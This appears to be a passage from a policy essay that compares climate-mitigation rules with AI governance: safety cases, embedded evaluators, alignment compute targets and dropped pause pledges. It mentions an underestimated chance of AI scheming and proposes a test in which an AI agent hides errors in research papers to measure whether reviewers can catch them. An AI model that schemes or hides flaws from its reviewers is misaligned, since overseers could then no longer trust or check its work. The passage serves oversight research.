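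In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. If such cases had to rest on existing evidence, a developer could not count on research that future AI systems might do. The proposal could therefore limit both the peak risk and what a plan may assume. How well it worked would depend on who judged the case and whether they could stop training.

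The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it develops AI, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

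| Climate rule | Nearest practice in AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the peak | Anthropic's former pledge to pause, and OpenAI's proposed safety cases | Anthropic dropped the pledge, and the safety cases are a proposal |
| Separate targets | OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its computing power for Superalignment | The team reportedly never got it, and the promise did not limit other work |
| Limit what a plan may assume | Safety cases, if they must rest on existing evidence | No agreed measure of what AI researchers can do |
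| Make those who rely on the solver pay | None close | Payment after a catastrophe may be impossible |
| State how large a part the solver plays | Chen and colleagues' claim about failures that people already understand | OpenAI's goal covers capability and alignment research together |

Separate targets are probably the easiest of these to copy. A company can count exactly how much computing power and staff time it gives to alignment. It could publish that figure alongside a limit on capability research, and the safety floor and risk ceiling described earlier would each require part of this. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday is more like a net target, because it combines research that makes AI safer with research that makes it more powerful. Publishing two separate figures instead would take little effort.

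Under an AI counterpart to Bednar's obligation, the developer would have to pay beforehand, for example by giving computing power to outside safety researchers each time it trains a more capable model. This is because a company that fails to remove its CO2 can still pay somebody else to do it, but nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed most people. Somebody other than the developer would also have to enforce the promise. Anthropic was able to drop its pledge by rewriting its own policy, and nobody could make OpenAI deliver the 20%.

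The advice to state how small a part removal can play applies only partly to AI. Researchers have good physical reasons to expect most climate mitigation to come from emission cuts. Nobody has comparable reasons to expect humans to do most alignment research, and AI systems may end up doing most of it. A developer can still state which parts of the research its plan expects AI systems to do, and what it will do if they can't.

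### Rules that need a tonne

Most of the climate rules depend on counting removal in tonnes. A government can limit how many tonnes a plan relies on, a company can be required to remove a certain number, and a researcher can check how many were removed. Carbon stored in a forest can be released by fire, and critics of net targets object to treating a tonne stored there as equal to a tonne never emitted. But disagreements about tonnes are usually about how much carbon a forest or removal plant has stored, and better measurement can narrow them.

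Alignment research has no unit like the tonne of CO2, so it is unclear what it would mean to limit how much of it a plan may assume, or to require someone to deliver a certain amount. A target for computing power can be measured, but it covers only what goes into the research, much as a government might report its spending on removal plants but not how much CO2 they captured.

Limiting peak risk is also difficult without a unit to measure it in, because people have to estimate the monthly risk of catastrophe largely by judgement. In the earlier example of ten papers, overlooking one shared assumption made the estimated chance of scheming about 3,000 times too low. A developer's estimate could therefore be under its ceiling while the real risk was far above it.

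Embedded evaluators could help because they can see things that are hard to summarise in a number. They could check whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, whether staff raised objections that the safety case leaves out, and whether reviewers had time to read what the AI systems produced. Their usefulness depends on whether they can publish what they find, and on who can dismiss them. They would be as limited as other reviewers when nobody knows how to judge the research itself.

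In one experiment that Bowkis and colleagues propose, an AI agent would hide errors in a set of research papers, and reviewers would try to find them. The share they found, say 70 out of 100, would measure how well people can check the research, which the plan to automate it depends on. The figure would probably be too optimistic, because the agent would hide the kinds of errors its designers had thought of, and the real ones might be stranger.

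A developer could use such a test the way the EU proposes to check its supply of foreign credits. It would publish a date, the share of hidden errors that reviewers must find by then, and the action it will take if they find fewer, such as stopping work on more capable models. Outside evaluators would run the test. The developer would have to set the required share before seeing any results, and a regulator or a contract would have to stop it changing the share afterwards.
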